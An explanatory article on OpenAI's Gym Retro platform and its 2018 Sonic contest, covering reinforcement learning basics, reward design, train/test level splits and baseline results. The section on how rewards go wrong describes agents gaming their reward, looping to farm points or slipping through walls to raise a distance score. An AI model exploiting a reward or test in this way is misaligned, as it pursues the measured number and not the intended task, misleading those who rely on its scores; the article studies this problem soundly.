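# Gym Retro, OpenAI's 2018 Sonic contest, and overfitting to training environments in reinforcement learning

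## How were game-playing agents trained and tested before 2018?

Gym Retro is software that turns old console video games into environments, simulated worlds where a program can learn by trial and error. OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, released a first version in April 2018 and ran a public competition on it. The competition scored programs on levels of the platform game *Sonic the Hedgehog* that they had never played. This was unusual. OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018) described the field's typical practice as testing a program in the same environment where it had trained. Practice on other Sonic levels helped, but the best entry that used it scored only about 5% higher than the best entry that learned each test level from scratch.

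### Learning from reward

The programs used reinforcement learning. In a platform game, for example, a character runs and jumps through a level towards an exit on the far right. The learning program, called the agent, receives an observation (the picture on the screen) and responds with an action (a combination of buttons). The game then moves forward slightly and returns a new picture and a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. Each round of this exchange is a timestep. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) describes the Sonic version set up for OpenAI, in which the picture is 320 by 224 pixels, the reward tracks how far right the character has moved, and a timestep lasts about a fifteenth of a second. An episode is one attempt at the level, and it ends when the character reaches the exit, loses a life or runs out of time. The time limit in Sonic is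 4,500 timesteps, or five minutes.

Nobody tells the agent which button was the right one. If the character jumps a pit, the reward for the ground beyond it arrives a moment later, mixed up with the effects of everything else the agent pressed. What the agent has to find is a policy, a rule for choosing actions from observations. In deep reinforcement learning, the branch of the field to which most of the Sonic agents belonged, that rule rests on a neural network. A good policy is one that earns a high return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

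$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at timestep $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1, usually 0.99. At that setting, a reward delayed by 100 timesteps (about seven seconds of Sonic) has 37% of the weight of an immediate one, and a reward delayed by 30 seconds has about 1%. The agent also has to explore by sometimes trying actions other than the one that currently has the highest estimate, since it has no other way to discover that its estimates are wrong.

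### PPO and Rainbow

Two algorithms recur in the history of the Sonic contest. One is OpenAI's Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) presented it as a simple and stable way to adjust a policy directly. The policy is a network that takes the screen as input and assigns a probability to each action. PPO plays for a short stretch with the current policy, estimates whether each action led to a better or worse result than expected, and adjusts the probabilities accordingly. Changing them too much based on a small sample is risky, so PPO removes the incentive for large changes. If the limit is 20% and a successful action had a probability of 0.30 when the agent took it, raising that probability above 0.36 earns no further credit. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that random behaviour scored 0 and the best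 result scored 1, the method averaged 0.82 with the limit and −0.39 without it. After a few passes over each batch of data, PPO discards it and collects more with the updated policy.

Rainbow instead trains a network to estimate the return to expect from each available action on a given screen, and the agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. This approach goes back to the deep Q-network, or DQN, which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at the London laboratory DeepMind introduced in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). DQN keeps its most recent million timesteps in a replay buffer and trains the network on random draws from it. In *Rainbow*, Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017) added six known improvements to DQN, then removed them one at a time to see which mattered. The two that mattered most were drawing more often on the stored timesteps where the network's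 prediction had been furthest off, and counting three steps of real reward before using an estimate for the rest. The other four deal with issues such as overestimated values and exploration.

Without a buffer of stored experience, learning can swing back and forth or get stuck. Mnih and colleagues gave the example of an agent that estimates moving left is best, so nearly all its new data comes from the left side of the screen until the estimate flips and the data shifts to the right. A buffer smooths this out by mixing experience from many past policies. It also lets the agent use each timestep in more updates. On the published Atari settings, Rainbow draws 32 stored timesteps after every four steps of play, so each timestep is used about eight times on average, whereas PPO uses each one three times and discards it. This hardly matters when game time is unlimited, but it matters a good deal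 when the rules cap how long an agent may play each level, as OpenAI's contest rules did.

### The Atari games and same-game scoring

In supervised learning, a program learns from labelled examples, such as captioned photographs. Researchers train it on some of the examples and test it on the rest. Otherwise, a program could score perfectly by memorizing the answer for every photograph it had seen, yet be useless on new ones. Overfitting means doing well on the training material through features or habits that fail on anything new.

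Reinforcement learning researchers did not routinely separate training data from test data, though they knew of the problem. Their standard test bed was the Arcade Learning Environment, a program that runs games for the Atari 2600, a console from 1977, and passes the screen and the score to an agent. In *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), its creators, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, called it poor practice to train and evaluate on the same data. They proposed that researchers tune their methods on five training games and then run them on fifty others.

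Only the algorithm's design and settings carried over from the five games to the fifty. The agent learned each test game from scratch over 5,000 episodes, then played 500 more episodes of the same game with learning switched off. Its score was the average over those 500 episodes.

DQN made this format famous. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, reported that DQN beat earlier machine-learning methods on 43 of 49 Atari games, using the same network design and tuning throughout. DQN trained a separate network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, points out that a network that had learned one game could not play another well.

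PPO and Rainbow were also evaluated on the games they had trained on. Schulman and colleagues ran PPO on 49 Atari games and compared algorithms by the reward they collected during training, either over the whole run or over its last 100 episodes, with no separate test. Hessel and colleagues did re-test the best version of each Rainbow agent after training. The median score across 57 games was 223% of a human expert's when episodes began in the usual way, with a short random pause, but 153% when they began from positions taken from human play. Hessel and colleagues took the difference as a sign of how far an agent had overfitted to the routes it usually followed through a game.

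Memorization also worked unusually well on the Atari games because they contain no randomness, so the same buttons pressed from the same starting point always lead to the same result. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated this with an algorithm called the Brute, which doesn't try to interpret the screen and mostly replays the best sequence of actions it has found so far. It outscored DQN on two of the five games tested, including *Asterix*, where it averaged 6,909 points to DQN's 3,501. The paper then introduced "sticky actions", a rule under which the game ignores the agent's new action a quarter of the time and repeats the previous one. Under this rule, the Brute's average on *Asterix* fell to 308 points, while DQN's fell only to 3,123, so DQN had learned more than a fixed sequence of button presses. Sticky actions leave the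 game itself unchanged, though, so an agent can pass this test without learning anything that would help it on a different level.

Scoring agents during training is a fair way to measure how well an algorithm learns. Machado and colleagues recommended reporting performance during training because they wanted agents that keep improving as they play. They thought that testing on entirely new problems would be ideal but impractical. They also criticized later researchers for applying the split between training and test games inconsistently. Some chose their settings using the whole collection of games, and others tuned them separately for each game.

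### Measuring what carries over

Suppose an agent practises on 40 levels of a platform game. Its developers then test it on 10 held-out levels, which it has not seen before, and compare it with a second agent that has never played any game.

| Agent | Average on the 40 practice levels | First attempts at the 10 new levels | New levels after one hour of play on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised on 40 levels | 6,000 | 2,000 | 3,500 |
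| Started from scratch | none | 300 | 2,500 |

The agent's average of 2,000 on the new levels is a zero-shot score, meaning that it did no further learning there. The generalization gap is the practice average minus the zero-shot average, or 6,000 − 2,000 = 4,000 points. If further training raised the practice average to 7,000 but lowered the zero-shot average to 1,800, the agent would be overfitting to its 40 practice levels.

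Next the developers let the first agent keep learning on each new level for an hour, starting from its existing network. This fine-tuning brings its score to 3,500. Transfer is the part of that score that comes from earlier practice. The second agent reached 2,500 with the same hour of play, so transfer comes to 1,000 points, or 40% of the second agent's score. If the developers had allowed only a handful of attempts on each new level, they would have been testing few-shot learning, though the boundary is loose. Nichol and colleagues placed their Sonic test, with its fixed allowance of play on each level, somewhere between zero-shot learning and learning with unlimited time.

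The gap and the transfer measure different things. The first agent has a large gap and still benefits from its practice. A small gap doesn't prove skill, either. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the example of a model that performs at random everywhere and so has a gap of zero. The gap can also mislead when the new levels are easier or harder than the old ones. The size of the transfer depends on the agent used for comparison. If the second agent had used a better algorithm and reached 3,300 in its hour, the first agent's 3,500 would be a gain of 6%.

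### Gym and Universe

OpenAI, founded in 2015, put much of its early effort into reinforcement learning, including supplying environments. In April 2016 it launched Gym, a free software library that gave very different tasks (Atari games, simulated robots, board games) the same interface. A program calls `reset` to begin an episode and `step` to send an action and get back the next observation, the reward and a flag that marks the end of the episode. Researchers could then run an agent written for one environment on another with little extra work.

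People scored agents in Gym the same way they had before. In *OpenAI Gym*, Brockman, Cheung and colleagues (2016) explained that supervised learning had hidden test sets, but the equivalent in reinforcement learning would have meant running every user's code on unseen environments, which they thought would take too much computation. They instead asked users to publish their code and a write-up so that others could judge whether an algorithm had overfitted to its task. They wrote that the tasks were, for the time being, "meant to be solved from scratch", and left transfer for later.

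Universe, which followed on December 5, 2016, was an attempt to achieve transfer through the number of environments, starting with a thousand. OpenAI wanted one agent that could use its experience in many environments to master unfamiliar ones quickly. Clark (2016), who worked at OpenAI, described in *Issue 19* of an AI newsletter the hope that Universe would advance reinforcement learning as great datasets had advanced other parts of the field. The agent connected to a remote desktop, saw the pixels and operated a virtual keyboard and mouse, so in principle any game or website could be used as an environment without access to its code. In the launch announcement, *Universe* (2016), OpenAI also promised a benchmark for transfer within weeks.

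Sixteen months after releasing Universe, OpenAI introduced Gym Retro and said that it had been unable to get good results from Universe because the environments ran asynchronously. The game carried on while the agent was still computing. Over the public internet, a picture took around 80 to 110 milliseconds to arrive, and an action took another 30 to take effect. An agent therefore had to cope with varying delays as well as the game itself.

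Universe environments also ran only in real time. The Arcade Learning Environment could run a game at up to 6,000 frames a second, a hundred times normal speed. The usual Atari training run of 200 million frames is about 38 days of play at normal speed, and with Universe, researchers could shorten that only by running many copies of the game at once.

The remaining problem was measuring reward. Each game stored its score differently, so OpenAI could not read it from memory as the Atari software did. Instead, it trained a neural network to read the digits off the screen, which meant coping with odd fonts, moving backgrounds and animations. OpenAI later said this kind of detection was often unreliable. That is a serious fault in a reinforcement learning environment, because the agent learns from the false rewards that misread scores produce. Only 100 of the 1,000 Flash games (small games that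 ran in a web browser) in the first release had a reward function.

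## How does Gym Retro turn a console game into a learning environment?

Gym Retro runs a game inside an emulator, a program that imitates a console's hardware, and reads the reward from the imitated console's memory. This design avoided the main faults of Universe. Each call to `step` advances the game by one frame, a sixtieth of a second, and then the emulator pauses until the next call. The game also runs as fast as the computer allows. Angry_Panda's *openAI的比赛retro contest的一些细节设置(Detail)*, a Chinese-language blog post that reproduces the contest's technical notes, gives a speed of about 1,000 frames a second on one processor core. At that speed, 18 hours of Sonic takes little more than an hour to run.

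### The parts of an integration

Different people wrote the emulators for different consoles, and the emulators work differently. Gym Retro controls them through libretro, a common interface that lets one program load a game, send button presses and read the screen image in any emulator that supports it. The same code can therefore run Stella for the Atari 2600, Genesis Plus GX for the Sega Genesis (sold outside North America as the Mega Drive) and Snes9x for the Super Nintendo. The Arcade Learning Environment worked only with Stella.

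An emulator has no rewards or episodes, so someone has to define them for each game. This work, called "integration" in Gym Retro, produces a small set of files.

| File | Contents | In *Sonic the Hedgehog* |
|---|---|---|
| ROM | The game's own code and data | The complete game |
| Save state | A snapshot of the whole console at one moment | The start of Green Hill Zone, Act 1 |
| Data file | Where the game keeps certain variables in memory, and in what format | Sonic's position, lives, rings, score |
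| Scenario file | How those variables determine the reward and the end of an episode | Reward for moving right; stop when a life is lost |

Save states matter most for testing agents on unseen levels. On a Genesis, a player has to get through the menus and beat the first level to reach the second. With a save state at the start of each level, a researcher can start an agent in any level and reserve some levels for testing.

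The agent normally receives only the screen image. Gym Retro uses the variables from memory to calculate rewards and decide when an episode ends, and also passes them to the programmer separately. To act, the agent sends a list of twelve ones and zeros, one for each button on the Genesis controller. Gym Retro blocks the Start button unless the integration allows it.

### From a memory address to a reward

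The Genesis stores Sonic's horizontal position in two bytes of memory. Gupta prints the game's data file in a tutorial on training a program to play Sonic. The file lists this variable as `x`, with the address 16764936 and the type `>i2`. The `>` means that the first byte counts in units of 256, the `i` means that the value can be negative, and the `2` is the number of bytes.

Suppose Sonic is at position 1,000. The two bytes contain 3 and 232, since 3 × 256 + 232 = 1,000. The agent holds the right button for one timestep and Sonic moves 24 units, so the bytes change to 4 and 0, which makes 1,024. Gym Retro's default is to reward the change in a variable, which here is 24. It multiplies the change by a number in the scenario file. Gupta used 10, so the agent receives 240 points. (Gym Retro does this for every frame, and the four frames of the timestep add up to the same total.)

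A scenario file can also penalize decreases. Gupta's doesn't, so an agent loses no reward by moving left and could in principle collect points forever by running back and forth over the same ground.

OpenAI's contest used a different rule because the levels vary in length. Its scenario file refers to a short Lua script, which Angry_Panda also reproduces. The script contains the position of each level's end, which is 9,568 for Green Hill Zone, Act 1, and spreads 9,000 points evenly over the distance from start to end. If Sonic starts at position 80, that distance is 9,488, so moving the same 24 units forward earns 24 ÷ 9,488 × 9,000, or about 22.8 points, and moving back 24 units loses the same amount. The script also ends the episode if the number of lives falls from one frame to the next.

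### The Retro Learning Environment

Bhonker, Rozenberg and Hubara (2016) connected learning agents to libretro before OpenAI did. Their paper, *Playing SNES in the Retro Learning Environment*, presented software that ran Super Nintendo, Genesis and Atari games through much the same interface as the Arcade Learning Environment. They estimated that libretro could make more than 7,000 games available, though their first version supported eight.

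OpenAI credited the Retro Learning Environment as the inspiration for Gym Retro and said it wrote a new platform for more flexibility. The earlier project defined its games in C++, which has to be compiled before it runs. Gym Retro's data and scenario files are in JSON, a plain text format for labelled values, so adding a game mostly means finding the right memory addresses and typing them in. The contest's Sonic reward also needed a Lua script, as did games such as *1942*, which updates its score over several frames.

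Bhonker and colleagues had also had trouble choosing a reward. In the racing game *F-Zero*, the score changes only at the end of each lap, which can take 30 seconds, or about 450 actions. With that reward, DQN did no better than random play. When they added the car's speed to the reward, their agents soon learned to finish first. In *Super Mario*, DQN could reach the end of the level using only the game's points, because coins and enemies tend to be to the right. It learned significantly faster with a bonus for moving right, and OpenAI's Sonic reward uses the same idea.

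### The two releases in 2018

The beta version of April 5, 2018 covered 62 Atari games and 30 Genesis games. The Genesis games came from a bundle that Sega sold on Steam.

OpenAI moved to the Genesis because it is more complex than the Atari 2600 and its games are better suited to transfer. Bhonker and colleagues report that the Atari 2600 has 128 bytes of memory and 18 possible button combinations, while the Genesis has 72 kilobytes and over 100. Genesis games also tend to have many levels that share their physics and the look of their objects but differ in layout and items, so an agent that has learned how Sonic jumps on one level can use that on the next. Atari games offered less opportunity for this. Nichol and colleagues noted that earlier attempts at transfer between Atari games had typically produced small gains, and suggested that the games might be too different for large ones.

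The full version followed on May 25, while the contest was still running. OpenAI's *Gym Retro* (2018) reports a new total of over 1,000 games from the Genesis, the Sega Master System, the NES, the Super Nintendo and the Game Boy, with preliminary support for four more consoles. Some integrations were unfinished, and OpenAI kept the new code on a separate branch until the contest ended so that it wouldn't break the entrants' programs. OpenAI intended the larger collection for studying transfer between different games, which it considered harder than transfer between levels of one game.

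OpenAI also released the tool it used for adding games. A user plays the game, saves a state at the first playable moment, and searches the console's memory for values that change along with the score or the number of lives. To check a possible address, the user changes the value stored there and keeps playing to see whether the number in the game changes too. If it doesn't, the address probably holds a copy, such as the high score.

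Gym Retro can also record play, and researchers can use recordings of human play as training data. The files are small because they contain only the starting state and the sequence of button presses. These are enough to reproduce the play because the games, like the Atari ones, contain no randomness. Gym Retro therefore has the weakness that the Brute had exposed, and its developers included a version of the Brute among the example programs. For the Sonic benchmark, Nichol and colleagues added randomness by delaying a quarter of the agent's actions by one frame.

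### How rewards go wrong

Reading memory is more dependable than reading digits off a screen, but the integrator still has to identify the variable correctly. Gym Retro's guide for integrators, *Game Integration*, lists many possible mistakes. Some games store each digit of the score separately. Others leave off the final zeros, so that 2,400 on the screen is 24 in memory. If the integrator assumes too few bytes, the reward stops tracking progress above a certain score. In the Sonic example, if only the second byte of `x` were read, the value would appear to fall from 232 to 0 as Sonic ran forwards. If the integrator assumes too many bytes, the reward may look correct until a later level, when the game uses the neighbouring byte for something else and the agent receives an enormous reward.

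The released software still contained errors of this kind. According to a change log entry reproduced in Safety CLI's *stable retro*, fixes to several games, including *Tiger-Heli*, might change their rewards. Scores from different versions of such a game may therefore not be comparable.

Even when the reward matches the game's score exactly, an agent can learn to collect points instead of finishing the game. OpenAI found this in numerous games. In *Cheese Cat-Astrophe* and *Blades of Vengeance*, the character got stuck in an endless loop, repeating a few moves that earned points quickly. The integrators' guide describes a common cause, an enemy that reappears each time the player defeats it. According to the guide, the ideal reward would be a single point for beating the game, since an agent can't earn it in any other way. But an agent that starts out playing more or less at random will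 almost never earn that point, so it has nothing to learn from.

Sonic's reward for moving right avoids the endless loops, at least when moving left loses as much reward as moving right gains. But it can be exploited in another way. OpenAI showed a policy trained with PPO that had learned to slip through the walls of a level, which took it further right and raised its score. The emulator had read Sonic's position correctly, and the reward was calculated as defined. A Sonic score therefore measures distance covered, and some of that distance may come from exploiting faults in the game, which a person would regard as cheating. These exploits also make transfer harder to measure, because a trick that works on one level might be useless on another.

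The frequency of rewards matters too. OpenAI reported that PPO does very well in games like *Gradius*, a shooting game in which every enemy brings points and survival depends on quick reactions. Existing algorithms struggled, it said, when rewards were rare or a game required planning more than a few seconds ahead. Bhonker and colleagues' results show that *Gradius III* requires both quick reactions and planning. Their agent learned to shoot and dodge, but it scored far below a human player because it spent each power-up immediately instead of saving several for a much larger effect.

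### From Gym Retro to stable-retro

OpenAI stopped developing Gym Retro fairly soon. It released the last version, *gym-retro 0.8.0*, on May 1, 2020, already labelled as in maintenance, which meant that users should expect only bug fixes and minor updates. That version supports Python, which most researchers use to write their agents, only up to version 3.8. People were still downloading it in March 2026, when Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software, counted 980 downloads in a month, although nobody had changed the code in the previous year. On May 29, 2026, OpenAI archived the *Gym Retro* repository, which keeps the code readable but prevents further changes to it.

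Development continues in stable-retro, a separate version that Mathieu Poliquin and other volunteers maintain under the Farama Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source reinforcement learning software. It works with Gymnasium, the successor to OpenAI's Gym, and with Python up to 3.12, and had reached version 0.9.9 by 2026. The Farama Foundation lists over 1,000 games and several consoles that OpenAI never covered, including the Nintendo 64, the Sega Saturn and the Dreamcast. Volunteers are still correcting memory addresses, and the Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* (2025) record several such fixes for the ice hockey game *NHL 94*.

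Stable-retro uses the same kinds of files as Gym Retro, so old integrations work with little change. Old programs need some editing because the package has a different name in Python code.

### Getting the games

Neither version includes the commercial games. Both come with *Airstriker*, a free Genesis game, for testing, and users have to find the other ROMs themselves. Each integration contains a hash, a short code computed from the contents of the ROM, and the import program accepts a file only if its hash matches. The check is necessary because another edition of a game may store its variables at different addresses.

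The Sonic games were easy to get in 2018. The contest page sent entrants to Steam, where the first game cost $5, according to Gupta. Mons explained in *58 Sega Genesis ROMs for under $10* that most of the games in Sega's Steam bundle were ordinary ROM files in a folder on the buyer's computer and needed only a new file extension.

New buyers can no longer use that route. SEGA (2022) withdrew the separate digital versions of the benchmark's three games, *Sonic the Hedgehog*, *Sonic the Hedgehog 2* and *Sonic 3 & Knuckles*, on May 20, 2022, with a few exceptions on Nintendo's Switch console. Engadget reported that anyone who didn't already own them would have to buy *Sonic Origins*, a collection of remastered versions. A remastered game is a different program, so it can't replace a ROM with the right hash. Sega then took the whole bundle off sale on December 6, 2024, and its Steam page now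 lists it as unavailable. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Sega are delisting over 60 classic games from Steam* (2024) confirmed that people who bought the games earlier can keep using them.

A researcher who wants to repeat the Sonic experiments can still install the software for free, but needs an old Steam purchase or another source for the three ROMs. OpenAI's *Getting Started* instructions for Gym Retro suggest a collection on the Internet Archive, a free online library. Gupta warned readers that downloading the Sonic ROM for free was illegal.

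## How did the Sonic contest measure transfer?

OpenAI believed that testing agents in the environments they trained in favours algorithms that memorize well and have many settings to tune. In April 2018 it offered two alternatives, a benchmark and a contest, which both tested agents on unseen Sonic levels. The benchmark, which Nichol and colleagues described in a technical report, uses only levels from the original games, so any researcher can run it. The contest used the same reward and allowed the same amount of play, but tested entrants on new levels made for it.

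### The split between training and test levels

The benchmark has 58 levels from *Sonic the Hedgehog*, *Sonic the Hedgehog 2* and *Sonic 3 & Knuckles*. Nichol and colleagues used three games to get as many levels as possible. The rules and controls are nearly the same in all three, though the last adds some moves and characters. Each game is divided into zones, and most zones have two or three acts, each of which counts as one level. Each zone has its own scenery and objects, which its acts mostly share, but their layouts differ. The benchmark leaves out acts that contain only a boss fight and acts that don't suit the reward, such as Scrap Brain Zone, Act 3, for which the contest's script has no finishing position.

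Nichol and colleagues chose the test levels by randomly picking 11 zones with more than one act, and then one act from each. They left the other 47 levels for training.

| Game | Zone | Test act | Training acts from the same zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sonic the Hedgehog* | Green Hill | 2 | 1, 3 |
| | Spring Yard | 1 | 2, 3 |
| | Star Light | 3 | 1, 2 |
| | Scrap Brain | 1 | 2 |
| *Sonic the Hedgehog 2* | Metropolis | 3 | 1, 2 |
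| | Hill Top | 2 | 1 |
| | Casino Night | 2 | 1 |
| *Sonic 3 & Knuckles* | Lava Reef | 1 | 2 |
| | Flying Battery | 2 | 1 |
| | Hydrocity | 1 | 2 |
| | Angel Island | 2 | 1 |

Every test level therefore shares a zone with at least one training level, so the benchmark mostly tests whether an agent can cope with a new arrangement of familiar elements. But only 15 of the 47 training levels share a zone with a test level. The other 32 can help only through what Sonic levels have in common across zones, such as the way the character runs and jumps.

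Some levels require more than running and jumping. In the test level Hydrocity Zone, Act 1, Sonic has to jump on a button to open a door. In the training level Mushroom Hill Zone, Act 2, he has to leap off a swing at exactly the right moment to reach a high platform.

### Actions that sometimes arrive late

Each action normally lasts four frames. The benchmark requires "sticky frame skip" to stop agents from replaying a fixed list of button presses, as the Brute did. Each new action has a 25% chance of starting one frame late, in which case the previous action continues for that frame.

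If an agent runs right for one timestep and jumps in the next, the game receives four frames of running and four of jumping when there is no delay, but five and three when the jump starts late. That sixtieth of a second can determine whether Sonic clears a pit. A recorded sequence with 20 button changes has only a 0.3% chance (0.75^20) of playing back exactly as before. An agent therefore has to watch the screen and adjust, or find sequences of presses that still work when the timing is slightly off.

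Sonic finishes a level by passing a set horizontal position within 4,500 timesteps. On levels that end in a boss fight, this position comes before the fight, because Nichol and colleagues wanted to test exploration, navigation and speed. An agent may not restart an episode early, even when an attempt is going badly.

### The reward for one attempt

On top of the 9,000 points for covering a level's whole distance, an agent earns up to 1,000 for finishing quickly. If $p$ is the fraction of the distance that Sonic has covered when the episode ends, the total is

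$$R = \begin{cases} 9000\,p & \text{if Sonic does not finish} \\ 9000 + 1000\left(1 - \dfrac{t}{4500}\right) & \text{if Sonic finishes at timestep } t \end{cases}$$

If Sonic dies 40% of the way through the level, the episode scores 0.4 × 9,000 = 3,600 points, however long it lasted. If Sonic finishes at timestep 1,500, a third of the way to the time limit, the episode earns the full 9,000 points plus two thirds of the 1,000-point bonus, for a total of about 9,667.

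The bonus has little effect, since finishing one second sooner adds about three points. It is also hard for an agent to learn from, because discounting reduces a bonus 1,500 timesteps away to less than a millionth of its full weight. Nichol and colleagues acknowledged that discounting might leave agents unable to use the bonus.

The reward for progress can mislead an agent because it falls whenever Sonic moves left, and some levels can't be finished without moving left. Nichol and colleagues traced a successful route through the first part of Labyrinth Zone, Act 2, a training level. Sonic runs right, has to go back left for a while, and then heads right again. An average player needs 20 to 30 seconds to go left and regain the lost ground, and the total reward passes its earlier peak only after that.

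This is hard to learn. Suppose Sonic reaches a dead end 20% of the way through a level and has to go back to the 12% mark to find the way on. The agent has 1,800 points at the dead end and keeps them if it stands there until time runs out. If it turns back and dies at the 12% mark, it ends with 1,080. Until the agent has found the whole route, its attempts to follow the right path score worse than standing still. Even after it has succeeded once, discounting gives little weight to a reward 20 to 30 seconds away.

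Researchers can reduce this problem by training their agents on a modified reward. For OpenAI's baseline agents (the standard methods it ran for comparison), the learning algorithm received a reward only when Sonic got further right than before in the current episode. Sonic could then go left without penalty, and running back and forth over old ground earned nothing. But this reward doesn't indicate when to turn back, and the benchmark score still uses the original reward.

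### Averaging over a million timesteps

Each agent plays each test level for 1 million timesteps, or about 18 hours of game time, and can learn throughout. It is not allowed to use what it learns on one test level when playing another.

The limit is essential to the measurement. Nichol and colleagues argued that with unlimited time, there would be no strong reason to think an agent needed earlier practice. They chose a million timesteps because existing algorithms could make some progress within that limit. They also warned that an agent might solve a level in far fewer timesteps without any transfer, and that mastering a Sonic level involves some memorization. Either would help an agent that starts from scratch, and so reduce the measured benefit of earlier practice.

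A level's score is the average total reward per episode, over every episode in the million timesteps. The benchmark score is the average of the 11 level scores. The agent is scored while it learns, so its first episodes count as much as its last ones. In the Atari protocol of Bellemare and colleagues, the agent finished learning before the scored episodes began.

In fact they can count for more, because bad attempts tend to be short. Suppose an agent first plays 1,000 episodes of 500 timesteps each and scores 2,000 points in each. It then learns to survive, and plays 200 episodes of 2,500 timesteps each at 8,000 points. Each group fills half of the million timesteps, but the average is

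$$\frac{1000 \times 2000 + 200 \times 8000}{1200} = 3000.$$

Weighting the average by playing time would give 5,000. Suppose a second agent has practised on other levels and can play the long, 8,000-point episodes from the start. It plays 400 of them and scores 8,000. The two agents are equally good by the end, yet their scores differ by 5,000 points. Practice on other levels can therefore raise an agent's score on this benchmark by helping it learn a level sooner, even if it doesn't eventually play the level better than an agent trained from scratch.

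The technical report also gives results from the end of each run, which can differ greatly from the average over the whole run. On Spring Yard Zone, Act 1, Rainbow learning from scratch averaged 1,788 points over the whole run but had reached 3,861 by the end.

### Submitting an agent to the contest

The contest ran from April 5 to June 5, 2018. OpenAI could not use the benchmark's 11 test levels to judge entries, because anyone who bought the games could practise on them. OpenAI let entrants train on any environments or data they liked and provided code for its baseline agents. It also released recordings of people beating the Sonic levels, which entrants could use to start their agents at random points along a level. This let an agent practise on later parts before it could reach them by itself.

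Entrants submitted their agents as Docker containers, which package a program with the other software it needs. This let OpenAI run the agents on its own machines without releasing the test levels. It ran a separate copy of each agent on each level, and each copy could keep learning as it played.

A run could take at most 12 hours of real time. According to the contest's technical notes, reproduced in *openAI的比赛retro contest的一些细节设置(Detail)*, this allowed about 43 milliseconds for each of a million timesteps. The game itself used about 4 milliseconds, which left 39 for choosing an action and updating the network. The machine had six processor cores and a single K80 graphics card, so entrants had to weigh a larger or more thoroughly trained network against the risk of running out of time, as the second-place team's agent did.

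### Two hidden sets of levels

During the contest, OpenAI tested each submission on five levels that it had made in a level editor and described as low-quality. It posted the results on a public leaderboard and gave entrants a score and a video of their agent playing one of the levels. OpenAI ran 4,448 evaluations for 229 teams, or about 20 per team.

With this much feedback, entrants could overfit to the five levels even though they never had the files. Each evaluation started with a new copy of the agent, so the network retained nothing from earlier submissions. But entrants could keep the changes that raised their score and drop the rest, and over many submissions the agent would become tuned to those five levels.

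*OpenAI Retro Contest Analysis* (2018), a contestant's account, describes this kind of tuning. The contestant adjusted a scripted agent through about 20 versions, usually judging each by its highest single score. The contestant also studied the video and identified four obstacles in the level it showed. At the third, the agent kept running back and forth at a spring. Videos of leading rivals showed that Sonic could get past by spinning into the spring, so the contestant added a spin move. The agent then got past the obstacle, but its best overall score fell, probably because the move hurt its performance on the four levels the contestant could not see. The contestant had tried to keep the changes general, fearing that an agent built around special situations might overfit to a single level.

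Luck can also inflate a leaderboard score. Suppose a team submits 20 equally good agents, and their scores vary by chance around 4,000 with a standard deviation of 200. The best of the 20 will typically score about 4,370. The team might credit its latest change for the improvement, but the same agent would score about 4,000 on new levels.

OpenAI therefore decided the winners on 11 new levels made by skilled level designers. After submissions closed, it ran the latest submission from each of the top ten entrants three times on each level with different random seeds, which reduced the effect of luck. Entrants had received no scores or videos from these levels, so they could not have tuned their agents to them.

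The leaderboard still determined which ten entrants reached the final, so an agent that generalized well but did poorly on the five editor-made levels would have been excluded. The order of the ten finalists changed only a little, which suggests that overfitting to the leaderboard had not badly distorted the ranking at the top. Leaderboard scores could still have been inflated if tuning helped every leading team to a similar degree.

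### What the final scores averaged

OpenAI published one final score for each of the top five teams but did not define it. Its announcement gives the winning score as 4,692 "after training", which could mean how well the agent played at the end of each run. But the benchmark averages scores over the whole run, and the contest otherwise followed the benchmark closely.

The scores of OpenAI's baseline agents also suggest that the contest score was probably an average over the whole run. Nichol and colleagues tested Rainbow on the benchmark both from scratch and after joint training, in which one network first learns all the training levels together. The jointly trained version was 8% ahead on whole-run averages, but the two were tied at the end of the run. In OpenAI's results for the contest's final, the jointly trained version was 10% ahead of the one trained from scratch. This isn't proof,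 because the final used different levels.

On that reading, the winning score of 4,692 includes the agent's weakest early attempts, and the agent probably played better by the end of each run. The winner's lead of about 5% over the best entry trained from scratch would then combine a better start on each new level with any difference in how well the agents eventually played it.

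## What did OpenAI's own baselines show?

OpenAI ran five algorithms on the benchmark's 11 test levels and had four people play the same levels. The best algorithm was joint PPO, which had practised on the 47 training levels, but the people scored more than twice as much. Nichol and colleagues report these averages:

| Player | Practice on the training levels | Benchmark score | Score at the end of the run |
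|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | none | 1,489 | 1,755 |
| JERK (a scripted agent) | none | 1,904 | 2,307 |
| Rainbow | none | 2,749 | 3,706 |
| Joint Rainbow | joint training | 2,969 | 3,704 |
| Joint PPO | joint training | 3,128 | 3,926 |
| Humans | two hours | 7,438 | – |

The benchmark score is an average over the whole run, while the last column shows how well the agent was playing by the end.

The people practised for two hours on the training levels and then played each test level for one hour, or 54,000 timesteps, about a twentieth of what the algorithms had. The human scores are averages over the whole hour, including first attempts. Four people is a small sample, but even their lowest average on any level, 6,005 on Metropolis Zone, Act 3, was more than twice the best algorithm's score there of 2,624.

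### Rainbow and PPO from scratch

Rainbow and PPO both started each test level with random weights, but Nichol and colleagues gave them some help. The Genesis controller's 12 buttons allow 4,096 combinations, most of them useless in Sonic, so the researchers allowed only seven: left, right, down, jump, left with down, right with down, and down with jump. They also gave both algorithms the modified reward, which doesn't penalize an agent for moving back to the left, and this raised Rainbow's performance considerably.

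Rainbow scored nearly twice as much as PPO. It kept most of its published Atari settings, but with a replay buffer half the usual size to save memory. The cap on playing time puts PPO at a disadvantage because PPO updated its network so rarely here. It collected 8,192 timesteps, made four passes over them, updating the network once per pass, and then discarded them. A million timesteps is only about 122 such batches, so PPO made fewer than 500 updates on each level. At its published Atari settings, Rainbow would make about 250,000 updates in the same number of timesteps, though each update uses only 32 timesteps.

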